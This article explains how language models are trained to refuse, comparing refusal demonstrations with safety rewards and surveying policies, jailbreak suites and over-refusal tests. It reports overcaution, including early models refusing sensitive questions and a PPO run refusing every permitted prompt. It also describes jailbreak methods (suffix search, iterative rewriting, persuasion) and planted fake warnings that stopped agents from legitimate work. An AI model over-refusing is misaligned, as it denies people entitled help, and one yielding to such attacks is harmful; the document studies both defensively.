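# Teaching language models to refuse: supervised refusal examples and safety rewards compared

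## How a language model is trained to refuse

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers who offer these models to the public usually train them to decline some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. They do this in post-training, after the model's initial training on a very large body of text. One method is to fine-tune the model on refusal demonstrations, which are examples that pair a harmful request with a written refusal. Another is to use reinforcement learning with a safety reward, a score (or a term in a score) that favours safe responses. Developers often use both, starting with the demonstrations.

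Either method can also make a model refuse requests that it should answer, which is called over-refusal. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, give the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process. The user only wants to stop a program, but the question is worded like one about killing an animal or a person. A harmless request that resembles a harmful one is called a boundary prompt. A model that refused everything would pass any test that only checks for harmful answers, so safety results mean little without a measure of over-refusal.

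### From pretraining to post-training

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in text, much of it from the internet. When given a question, a pretrained model often continues the text without answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and a note on the Gregorian calendar. Pretraining also doesn't teach a model to refuse reliably. The training text inevitably includes unsafe material, as Lu and colleagues point out, and a harmful prompt can lead the model to produce more of it.

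Lambert divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the model the format of a conversation and the basics of following instructions. Preference fine-tuning adjusts the model towards responses that people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains it on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Refusal training happens mainly in the supervised and preference stages, because there is no answer key for whether a model should have refused.

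### The supervised pass

In a supervised pass the model imitates demonstrations. People, or another model, write a response to each prompt, and training raises the probability that the model will produce that response. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}}\;\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log \pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$$

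Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is its demonstration, made up of the tokens $y_1$ to $y_n$, and $y_{<k}$ is the tokens before position $k$. The model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns the probability $\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})$ to the next token of the demonstration. The outer sum runs over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and dividing by the number of demonstrations, $|\mathcal{D}|$, gives an average. The whole expression is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrations. Tokens that the model finds less probable add more to the loss. A token with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one with probability 0.01 adds about 4.6.

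To teach refusal, a developer adds refusal demonstrations to $\mathcal{D}$ alongside ordinary pairs of instructions and responses. The formula stays the same, with no separate term for harm, no examples of what to avoid, and no term for prompts outside $\mathcal{D}$.

### Reinforcement learning against a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model that developers train on comparisons between responses. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had workers rank four to nine responses to each prompt, then fitted the reward model so that the difference between two responses' scores gives the log-odds that a worker prefers one to the other. A response that scores one point higher than another therefore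 has about a 73% chance of being preferred.

The standard objective is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, $\mathcal{D}$ contains only prompts, $y$ is a response generated by the current model $\pi_\theta$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, usually taken after the supervised pass. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the current model's responses. It is zero when the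 two models behave identically and grows as their behavior diverges. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

The developer can include a safety reward in $r$ either by training the reward model on comparisons that include harmful requests, or by keeping a reward model for helpfulness and adding a separate safety term to its score. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) used the second method in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, with a safety term built from written rules.

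According to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the KL penalty keeps the model close to the kind of response on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. A stock refusal could easily become that answer. The strength of the penalty varies in practice. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set its coefficient, $\beta$, to 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 0.04, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, leaves the penalty out. These values are not directly comparable because the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward.

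Three algorithms recur in work on refusal:

- **Proximal policy optimisation (PPO)**, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limits each update by removing the incentive to move a probability more than a set fraction, typically 20%, from its previous value. It usually relies on a learned value function, which estimates the score to expect, so that training responds to how far a response beats or misses that estimate.
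- **Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO)**, from *DeepSeekMath*, does without the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage, which is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.
- **Direct preference optimisation (DPO)**, from Rafailov and colleagues, aims at the same objective without a separate reward model or any sampling during training. It takes pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other, measuring both against the reference model.

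These methods also learn from different sources of responses. Supervised fine-tuning uses responses written by demonstrators. DPO normally uses responses sampled once, before training starts, while PPO and GRPO keep sampling from the model as it changes. *DeepSeekMath* compared two sources on mathematics problems by fine-tuning on filtered responses from either the current model or the original supervised model. Responses from the current model gave clearly better results, but only late in training, after the two models had diverged. The source also matters for over-refusal, because a model's mistaken refusals appear only in its own output.

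### A harmless prompt refused 30% of the time

Suppose that a model wrongly refuses the question about the Python process 30% of the time, and the developer then runs supervised fine-tuning on refusal demonstrations for other prompts, all of them harmful. The loss has no term for the Python question, so it doesn't measure or correct these wrong refusals. Their rate may still change, because all prompts share the same parameters, and it is likely to rise. Lu and colleagues found that refusals of harmful prompts and of boundary prompts rose together during this kind of fine-tuning. To lower the rate, the developer would have to know about the problem and add a demonstration that answers this question or one like it.

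Suppose the developer uses GRPO and samples a group of eight responses to the question. The expected number of refusals is 2.4. The group will contain two or three refusals 55% of the time and none only 6% of the time. If the reward is 1 for an answer and 0 for a refusal, a group with two refusals has a mean reward of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each refusal gets an advantage of −1.73 and each answer +0.58. The update therefore makes refusals less likely and answers more likely, without anyone having to write an example answer or notice the fault beforehand.

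This works only if the question is among the training prompts and the reward penalises refusing it, which is why Mu and colleagues included boundary prompts in their reinforcement learning set. If refusals and answers received the same reward, every response would score exactly the group mean, and the reward would not change the model's behaviour. If refusals received a higher reward, training would make the model refuse the question more often. Small groups also miss rare faults. If the model refuses 1% of the time, a group of eight responses contains a refusal only about 8% of the time.

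The KL penalty limits how far the rate can move. Rafailov and colleagues give the exact solution of the objective:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If all answers to the question share one score and all refusals share another, the solution multiplies the odds of refusing by $\exp(-\Delta/\beta)$, where $\Delta$ is the lead of answers over refusals. From a starting rate of 30%, the outcomes are as follows.

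| Lead of answers over refusals | Refusal rate at the optimum |
|---|---|
| $-\beta$ (refusals score higher) | 54% |
| 0 | 30% |
| $\beta$ | 14% |
| $2\beta$ | 5% |
| $3\beta$ | 2% |

The final refusal rate also depends on the starting rate. If supervised training had raised the refusal rate for this question to 60%, a reward lead of $2\beta$ for answering would lower it to 17% instead of 5%. Actual training only approximates the optimum, but a more cautious starting model still needs a larger reward for answering to reach the same refusal rate.

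### What "reward shaping" means

Adding a safety term to a reward often goes by the name of reward shaping. In its original sense the phrase refers to extra rewards that guide a learner towards a goal it would otherwise find slowly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. A policy, in reinforcement learning, is the rule by which a learner chooses its actions; for a language model it is the distribution $\pi_\theta$ over responses. Their answer was a term of the form

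$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after an action, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The potential $\Phi$ can be any function that assigns a number to each state. Any other kind of added term may change the best policy, unless one assumes more about the task.

Klassen (2016) illustrates the danger with a bicycle in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each move loses one point and reaching the goal earns 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds three points for every move towards the goal. A move forward and a move back now earn a net one point, so the learner can score more by repeating them forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm, whom Klassen quotes, had this problem in 1998, when their learner rode in circles around its starting point. Basing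 the bonus on a potential that rises by three points with each step towards the goal fixes the problem, because each step back then loses those three points.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. If $\gamma$ is 1 and the potential is zero once the response is complete, the added terms cancel along the response, leaving only minus the potential of the prompt. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves this for any task of fixed length. Shaping therefore changes the reward of every response to a given prompt by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. Similarly, Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under the objective with the KL penalty, two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt have the same optimum. Shaping in the strict sense can still help a model learn. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses it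 to provide a denser signal within each response and proves that the best policy does not change.

A safety term, by contrast, must make a refusal score higher than a harmful answer that would otherwise have scored above it, and a potential-based term cannot do that. "Reward shaping" is thus a loose name for it, and the guarantee of Ng, Harada and Russell does not apply. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) gives the same warning about improvised bonuses and penalties in general. A mistake in the safety term therefore changes which behaviour counts as best. If the term makes refusal the higher-scoring response to a boundary prompt, the objective rewards over-refusal, and longer training produces more of it.

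### Where the two routes came from

Both routes go back to work published in 2022. That March, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that they trained in three steps. They fine-tuned it on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, fitted a reward model to rankings on 33,000 prompts, and then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts. This sequence became the usual pattern for post-training, but its first use did not teach refusal. The workers who produced the training data were told to put helpfulness first, even when a user asked for something harmful. The model followed most harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The team left refusals to later work. Lu and colleagues credit *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, from 2023, with showing that mixing refusal demonstrations into ordinary fine-tuning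 data could make a model much safer.

In April 2022, Bai and colleagues taught refusal through the reward, with no supervised training on written demonstrations. Crowdworkers held conversations with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Some asked for ordinary help and picked the more helpful response, while others tried to provoke harmful output and picked the more harmful one. The researchers then trained a reward model on both sets of choices and used its scores as the reward for PPO. *Constitutional AI* (December 2022) describes the resulting model as significantly more harmless than one trained for helpfulness alone.

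Some models in the same project also over-refused. Many of the early ones gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues explained that harmlessness was easier to learn than helpfulness. A model only has to recognise that a prompt is harmful to reply with something like "I can't answer that", which probably earns a very good score. Being helpful takes far more skill, so training had pushed harmlessness too far before the models became helpful enough.

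The instructions to the crowdworkers made the problem worse. Workers on the harmful prompts always picked the worse response, so the data showed what to avoid but not much about what a good reply looks like, such as one that explains why the request is dangerous and tries to talk the user out of it. The team partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and planned to later have workers choose the best response to harmful requests.

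## Deciding what to refuse and collecting the prompts

Before training a model to refuse, a developer has to decide which requests it should refuse and what a good refusal looks like. Some projects have used a model to judge responses, with instructions such as "choose the response that is less harmful". Mu and colleagues objected that this leaves the definition of harm to the judge. They start from a written content policy, which defines which requests are unsafe, and a written behaviour policy, which sets out how the model should respond to each kind.

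### A published example

Mu and colleagues published a simplified example, and they stress that a real product would need to cover many more harms. The example's content policy has four areas (erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm), each with its own categories. The behaviour policy gives every category one of three response types. A hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. In a soft refusal, the model also declines, but with more care, for example by acknowledging the user's emotional state when they ask for a method of self-harm. The third type, "comply", means answering as helpfully as possible.

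| Content area | Comply | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Erotic content | Classifying, translating or summarising text; educational questions | Illegal sexual content (hard refusal) |
| Hate speech | Classifying text; summarising historical events | Hateful content (hard refusal) |
| Criminal advice | Classifying text; news and historical accounts | Advice or instructions for wrongdoing (hard refusal) |
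| Self-harm | Neutral, discouraging or recovery-related content; fiction | A stated wish to self-harm, or a request for instructions or encouragement (soft refusal) |

Every area has a comply category, so the topic alone never determines the response. The model should write a story in which a character commits suicide, but it should respond with a soft refusal when users say that they want to end their own lives. Keeping the two policies separate also makes them easier to revise. A company that finds its refusals too cold can rewrite the behaviour policy without reconsidering which requests are unsafe.

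### Why boundary prompts belong in the set from the start

If the content policy lists only unsafe requests, nobody will collect the harmless requests that resemble them, so reinforcement learning can't correct the model when it wrongly refuses those.

Mu and colleagues found that including boundary prompts in the set is not enough to prevent over-refusal. To train one version of their model on human judgements, they had annotators who knew the policies well collect four responses to each prompt and rate them from 1 to 7. They trained a reward model on these ratings and ordinary helpfulness data, then ran PPO. This model refused every prompt in the evaluation set that it should have answered.

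The problem came from the responses that the annotators had collected. Only a third of the comply prompts came with a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model's training data had three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The reward model then scored refusals of harmless requests almost as high as helpful answers. The safety data made up only 1% of its training data, but that was enough to ruin the run. To fix this, the team replaced one of the weaker responses to each comply prompt with a refusal from a list of about 50. The retrained model no longer refused every request.

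A developer therefore needs both boundary prompts and examples that mark refusing them as wrong. It helps to check for both early, because the team discovered the imbalance only after the first PPO run.

### Finding the prompts

Mu and colleagues used about 6,700 conversations for reinforcement learning, each ending with a user message. They found and labelled these with a moderation classifier, a model that detects both requests for unsafe content and depictions of it. They trained their own classifier, similar to the one OpenAI offers developers. Because a moderation classifier flags depictions as well as requests, it also finds some boundary prompts, such as a request to summarise a news report about a murder. If no classifier covers a policy, a developer can instruct a general language model to find and label the prompts.

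Keyword filters take less compute than a moderation classifier but are less accurate. A search for "kill" finds the question about the Python process along with real requests for help with murder, and it misses harmful requests phrased in neutral language. Keyword filters are therefore a poor way to label prompts, but they can help a developer find boundary prompts. The developer can have people check prompts that contain an alarming word but that the moderation classifier rates as harmless.

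Model-written variants can fill the remaining gaps. The developer gives a language model a known prompt and asks it to reword the prompt or write a harmless request with the same vocabulary. These variants need fresh labels, because a small change in a prompt can change the right response. OpenAI (2025) gives examples in the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave. The model should list some common shoplifting methods for a shopkeeper who asks what to look out for, but refuse someone who asks how to get away with shoplifting. It should also answer a question about the volume of a spherical bomb, which is school geometry, unless the user wants the figure to buy enough explosives.

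Sometimes the context of a request changes how the model should respond. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user mentions losing a job and being unable to pay the rent, then asks where to buy an ordinary household item that could be used for self-harm. The model should respond to the possible danger instead of naming a shop. A keyword filter would probably miss this prompt, and so would an annotator who saw only the final question.

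### How labels go wrong

Mu and colleagues could compare human and automatic labels for the same prompts.

| Response type | Prompts, by human label | Prompts, by automatic label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 2,995 | 3,230 | 85% |
| Hard refusal | 3,152 | 2,959 | 90% |
| Soft refusal | 604 | 562 | 96% |

Each agreement rate is the share of prompts with a given automatic label that people labelled the same way. For instance, people agreed with 85% of the automatic "comply" labels. The rates imply that the automatic and human labels differed on about 800 prompts, or 12% of the whole set. On roughly 480 of these, the automatic label was "comply" and the human label was a refusal. On about 250, the automatic label was a refusal and the human label was "comply". The rest were disagreements about the type of refusal. A developer who trains on the automatic labels will therefore reward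 some answers that people would call unsafe and penalise some that people would want.

When the prompts are grouped by their human labels, the automatic labels match about 92% of the comply prompts, 89% of the soft refusals and only 84% of the hard refusals. They therefore miss about one in six of the requests that people thought the model should flatly refuse. The 90% in the table leaves out these missed requests because the automatic labels put them in other groups.

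Human judgements can also be flawed. In one experiment, some annotators ranking responses to users who had written about self-harm preferred those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped people in other countries. Mu and colleagues point out that fixing this kind of mistake often means relabelling the data or collecting it again. A more specific instruction can prevent it. OpenAI's model answer for such a case includes the US number and advice for users elsewhere to look for local services.

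Even experienced annotators needed regular correction. The team reviewed a sample of their labels every week to look for gaps in the instructions. The team had at first asked for diverse responses to each prompt, but later had to explain with examples what "diverse" meant.

### Judging the request or judging the response

Intent is especially hard to label. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) had a model sort prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious. A dual-use prompt can serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. For example, a security tester or a thief could ask for help exploiting a particular software flaw. The classifier tended to be cautious, labelling some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

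OpenAI's earlier policy on wrongdoing depended on this kind of judgement. The model was supposed to refuse if a prompt asked for advice or instructions for wrongdoing, or looked too much like it did. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the weakness of this approach with two prompts that ask for the same technical information about setting off a firework material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered the one that reads like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which sounds slightly more suspicious. A full answer would have been equally dangerous in both cases.

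Biology has the same problem on a larger scale, because most high-risk questions in the field are dual-use. If a model can only answer or refuse, a strict policy turns away students and researchers, while a lenient one may let it give dangerous details.

OpenAI therefore changed its policy on wrongdoing to focus on "meaningful facilitation", or whether a response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. Procedural guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas for wrongdoing can count as facilitation, while general information usually stays allowed. If a user asks about car thieves' most effective strategies, the model may give a broad overview of commonly known methods. Yuan and colleagues thought the older policy had suited early models such as GPT-4, but that newer models, which reason before answering, could handle finer distinctions.

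Intent still matters under the new policy if the user states it. When someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should politely refuse, even if the information they ask for is general enough that it would otherwise be allowed.

Under the newer policy, developers label each prompt with a safety category, such as privacy or wrongdoing, rather than with a decision about whether to answer it. A specification for each category separates safe responses from unsafe ones. A wrong guess about the user's intent then does less damage, but the grader has to judge how much detail is too much, which is harder than checking whether a response is a refusal. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way, with a reward that combines scores for safety and helpfulness.

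There is still a good case for a clear refusal boundary. Yuan and colleagues accept that refusal training works well against openly malicious prompts. A flat refusal also gives away no information, whereas a partial answer can give a persistent user somewhere to start. Attackers often begin with a respectable pretext, such as coursework, and then push from general discussion towards specifics.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a broader defence of explicit rules. A model rarely knows the user's full situation or intentions, or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. Specific rules make its behaviour more predictable and more consistent across similar prompts, and they give people something definite to debate. If the only rule were to be helpful and safe, the model would have to decide which content to refuse.

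These arguments support clear rules, but the rules don't have to depend on intent. A boundary based on apparent intent produced opposite responses to the same question in the two firework prompts. A rule about what the response contains can be just as firm, and nobody has to guess why the user is asking to apply it. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, for example, the model must not give a precise recipe for methamphetamine for any reason, including historical interest, but it may describe the drug and its dangers in general terms.

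### Where published policies draw the line

The 2025 *Model Spec* combined rules about responses with rules about intent. OpenAI wanted its models to refuse users who stated an illicit purpose, even if the same information would be fine in another context, because helping would amount to endorsing the plan. When the purpose was unclear and no other rule applied, the models were to assume good intentions. They were not supposed to decide whether to refuse by questioning users about their intent.

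The document also allowed the model to translate, summarise or classify most restricted material that users supplied themselves, as long as it didn't add anything or fill in missing details. OpenAI reasoned that a user who already has the text gains little dangerous ability from a translation. The exception did not cover sexual content involving minors, which the model must never produce.

OpenAI has revised the document since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. One of the new edition's five core values is harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's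 actions. The new edition also adds guidance on using context, such as earlier conversations, to understand what a person wants.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the previous one and found little change in philosophy or practice, with the "red line" principles unaltered. He also complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. This is a drawback for anyone collecting boundary prompts, because annotators most need guidance on difficult cases.

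Anthropic relies more on explaining its reasons. *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on how the company wants its Claude models to behave, and it plays a direct part in their training. When Anthropic introduced a new version in January, in *Claude's new constitution* (2026), it emphasised that the document explains its intentions and the reasons behind them. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action.

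Both companies also have separate rules for users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to everyone who submits inputs to its products, and the company can warn users or suspend their access if it suspects a violation. People who break OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) may also lose access. These rules can deal with misuse that a model can't detect from a prompt. In the 2025 *Model Spec*, for example, OpenAI left many cases of spam and scams to its usage policies, because the harm depends on what people do with the text afterwards. A content policy therefore doesn't need to make the model refuse every request that someone could misuse.

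## Choosing tests for jailbreaks and over-refusal

A developer with a policy and a set of labelled prompts still needs to test whether training has worked. Most public tests measure only harmful answers or only over-refusal. Testing for both requires a set of harmful prompts, a set of harmless ones and a grader, which is the model or rule that classifies each response as harmful, helpful or a refusal.

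### What a jailbreak suite contains

A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to make a model answer a request it would normally decline. A jailbreak suite is a fixed set of harmful requests, often with attack methods that disguise them and a grader for the responses. The usual result is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that obtain a harmful answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it as

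$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here $y$ is the harmful behaviour that the tester wants to provoke. The attack $g$ turns it into $N$ test prompts, $x_1$ to $x_N$. The model $f$ responds to each with $T$ tokens, and the classifier $c$ returns 1 if the response shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. HarmBench fixes $T$ at 512 because, with the keyword graders of earlier papers, changing the response length could shift the success rate by up to 30%.

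HarmBench has 510 behaviours. Of these, 200 are ordinary requests, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of background and 110 with an image. The background makes the requests harder to satisfy with a search engine. In a small trial, a member of the HarmBench team searched Google for 20 behaviours from each of several datasets and found half of those from AdvBench, an older set, but none of HarmBench's requests with background.

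Three other suites differ mainly in how their designers chose the prompts:

- **JailbreakBench**, from Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, has 100 harmful behaviours and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. One harmful request is for a business plan for a fake charity, and its harmless partner asks about businesses that have misused donations.
- **StrongREJECT**, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, has 313 prompts in six categories. Each has a factual answer that a person could find online within an hour, which makes responses easier to check.
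- **SORRY-Bench**, from Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, has ten requests in each of 44 categories. Older datasets had nearly three times as many prompts about fraud as about self-harm, so their averages said little about the rarer topics. The team also reworded all 440 requests in 20 ways, which added 8,800 prompts.

The suites also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Mazeika and colleagues count any clear attempt at the behaviour, even if the model writes a program that doesn't run, because they want to separate the model's willingness from its ability. Souly and colleagues score how useful the response would be to the attacker:

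$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

The first term is 0 for a refusal. The grader rates the other two qualities from 1 to 5, and the formula uses those ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A response that doesn't refuse and gets 4 for being specific and 2 for being convincing therefore scores 0.5.

Souly and colleagues adopted this measure after trying to reproduce a published attack with a claimed success rate of 43% against GPT-4. Most of the responses they got were vague or incoherent. They then tested 37 attacks and found that the ones that made models most willing to respond also tended to make the responses worse. Even GPT-4o's score on ordinary exam questions fell when the team disguised the questions using the same methods.

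Counting how often a model tries to answer harmful requests is better for comparing two ways of training refusals than scoring how useful its answers are, because it isolates the behaviour the training is supposed to change. Scoring usefulness comes closer to measuring the actual danger, but a more capable model can score worse without being more willing to help.

### Kinds of attack

Most automated attacks in these suites fall into three groups. In the first, a program searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its response by agreeing. The search usually requires access to the model's parameters, although some of the strings it finds also work on other models. In the second, another language model repeatedly rewrites the request, using the target's replies to guide each revision. The third group relies on persuasion, such as an appeal to authority. Suites often also include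 handwritten templates and the plain request.

Averaging over attacks can hide a serious weakness. Mazeika and colleagues tried 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, though each attack had a low success rate against at least one model. Robustness did not increase with size within a model family but varied a lot between families, which suggests that training matters more than size. Persuasion was especially effective in tests by Xie and colleagues, raising GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers from 30% to between 82% and 95%, depending on the technique.

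### When every refusal counts as safe

HarmBench, StrongREJECT and SORRY-Bench contain only requests that their designers wanted models to decline, so they can't detect over-refusal.

A lower score on SORRY-Bench, meaning fewer harmful answers, isn't always better. The benchmark's 44 categories include legal advice, which most of the tested models gave. Gemini 1.5 Flash refused every one of those requests, which helped it get one of the lowest scores. Under a policy that allows legal advice, those refusals would be errors. GPT-4o mostly answered requests for advice on adult topics, in line with OpenAI's policy at the time, and got a worse score for it. Xie and colleagues publish results for each category so that developers can leave out categories their policies permit.

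Adding harmless prompts to a test won't reveal over-refusal if the grader checks only for harmful content. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) gives the example of LlamaGuard-3, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. When a model refuses a harmless prompt, the classifier correctly labels the refusal "safe". The grader for the harmless prompts has to check for refusals instead.

### Over-refusal sets

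The question about killing a Python process resembles a prompt in *XSTest*, a small handwritten test by Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023). It has 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings or a figure of speech, while others ask about violence in a video game, a historical event or a fictional character's private details. The team edited the safe prompts slightly to produce 200 unsafe ones, such as a question about killing a person. The unsafe prompts expose models that do well on the safe ones by answering everything.

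Röttger and colleagues labelled the responses by hand and separated full refusals from partial ones, in which a model both declines and answers. With Meta's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%. Without it, the figures fell to 14% and 16%. The model's parameters were the same in both tests, so a comparison of training methods has to use the same system prompt throughout.

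XSTest has since become too easy. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its safe prompts in August 2026. That is between one and seven prompts, too few to rank the models with any confidence, though XSTest can still reveal a badly over-cautious model.

Larger sets use language models to write the prompts. For *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) had a model with few safety restrictions write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then turn each into five harmless prompts that other models might still refuse. Three more models voted on whether these prompts were harmless. This produced 80,000 prompts, plus 600 harmful ones as a check. A harder subset contains about 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models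 refused.

Judged against expert labels, the voting models rejected 4% of the safe prompts and let through 16% of the harmful ones. Cui and colleagues estimated that if 10% of the prompts were harmful before the vote, 1.8% would be harmful afterwards. That would be about 1,400 prompts across the whole set. The hard subset probably has a higher share of harmful prompts, because models are more likely to refuse them. A developer who uses this subset should therefore check a sample by hand and shouldn't expect the ideal refusal rate to be exactly zero.

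*FalseReject* (2025) adds 16,000 harmless prompts in 44 categories. The prompts, which several models wrote by interacting with one another, are harder for current models than those in XSTest. Other tests cover systems that handle more than text. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tests models that accept audio, and the worst of them, Gemini 2.5, refused 66% of the harmless requests on average.

For agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, over-refusal means failing to act. AgentAbstain has 263 pairs of tasks, each with one version the agent should complete and one it should hold back from. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) placed fake warnings in documents that agents read during 51 of these pairs. The warnings stopped Gemini 3 Flash from doing legitimate work in 10% of the pairs, and the figure rose to 86% when Xiao also told the model to put caution first. With this instruction,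 the model still completed 96% of the tasks that had no fake warning, so an ordinary over-refusal test would have missed the problem.

### How accurate the graders are

The simplest grader looks for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts a response without one as a successful attack. Moderation tools score how toxic or otherwise objectionable a text is. Classifiers are trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless responses. A model judge is a general language model given written grading instructions.

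Chao and colleagues compared six graders on 300 responses, including 100 to harmless XSTest prompts. Three experts, who agreed about 95% of the time, supplied the correct labels. In the table, a false alarm is a harmless response graded as harmful, and a miss is a harmful response graded as harmless.

| Grader | Agreement with experts | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
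| Llama Guard (classifier) | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 (classifier) | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 (model judge) | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama 3 70B (model judge) | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

Keyword matching raises so many false alarms because a response can be useless or harmless without containing an apology. Souly and colleagues found the same tendency when they compared graders with human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Keyword matching rated attacks 0.48 too high on average. OpenAI's moderation tool rated them 0.16 too low, and its average error was 0.76 on the responses that people found at least partly harmful. The tool may have missed so many harmful responses because practical instructions can be dangerous without any offensive language.

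A small trained classifier can match a much larger judge. Xie and colleagues used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each judge agreed with human labels, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. GPT-4o scored 0.79 and took about 260 seconds to grade the 440 responses. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, fine-tuned on 2,640 human labels, scored 0.81 and took 11 seconds. Keyword matching scored 0.37, and Perspective API, a moderation tool, scored 0.01. Llama 3 8B often refused to give a verdict because its grading instructions included the harmful request.

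A grader's agreement with human labels doesn't carry over reliably from one test to another. The HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels 93% of the time on its designers' data but only 78% in the JailbreakBench comparison, where it wrongly flagged many responses to XSTest prompts. Each of the four teams found that the grader it chose was the most accurate or close to it. Before trusting any grader, a developer should check it against human labels on a sample of responses from the model under test.

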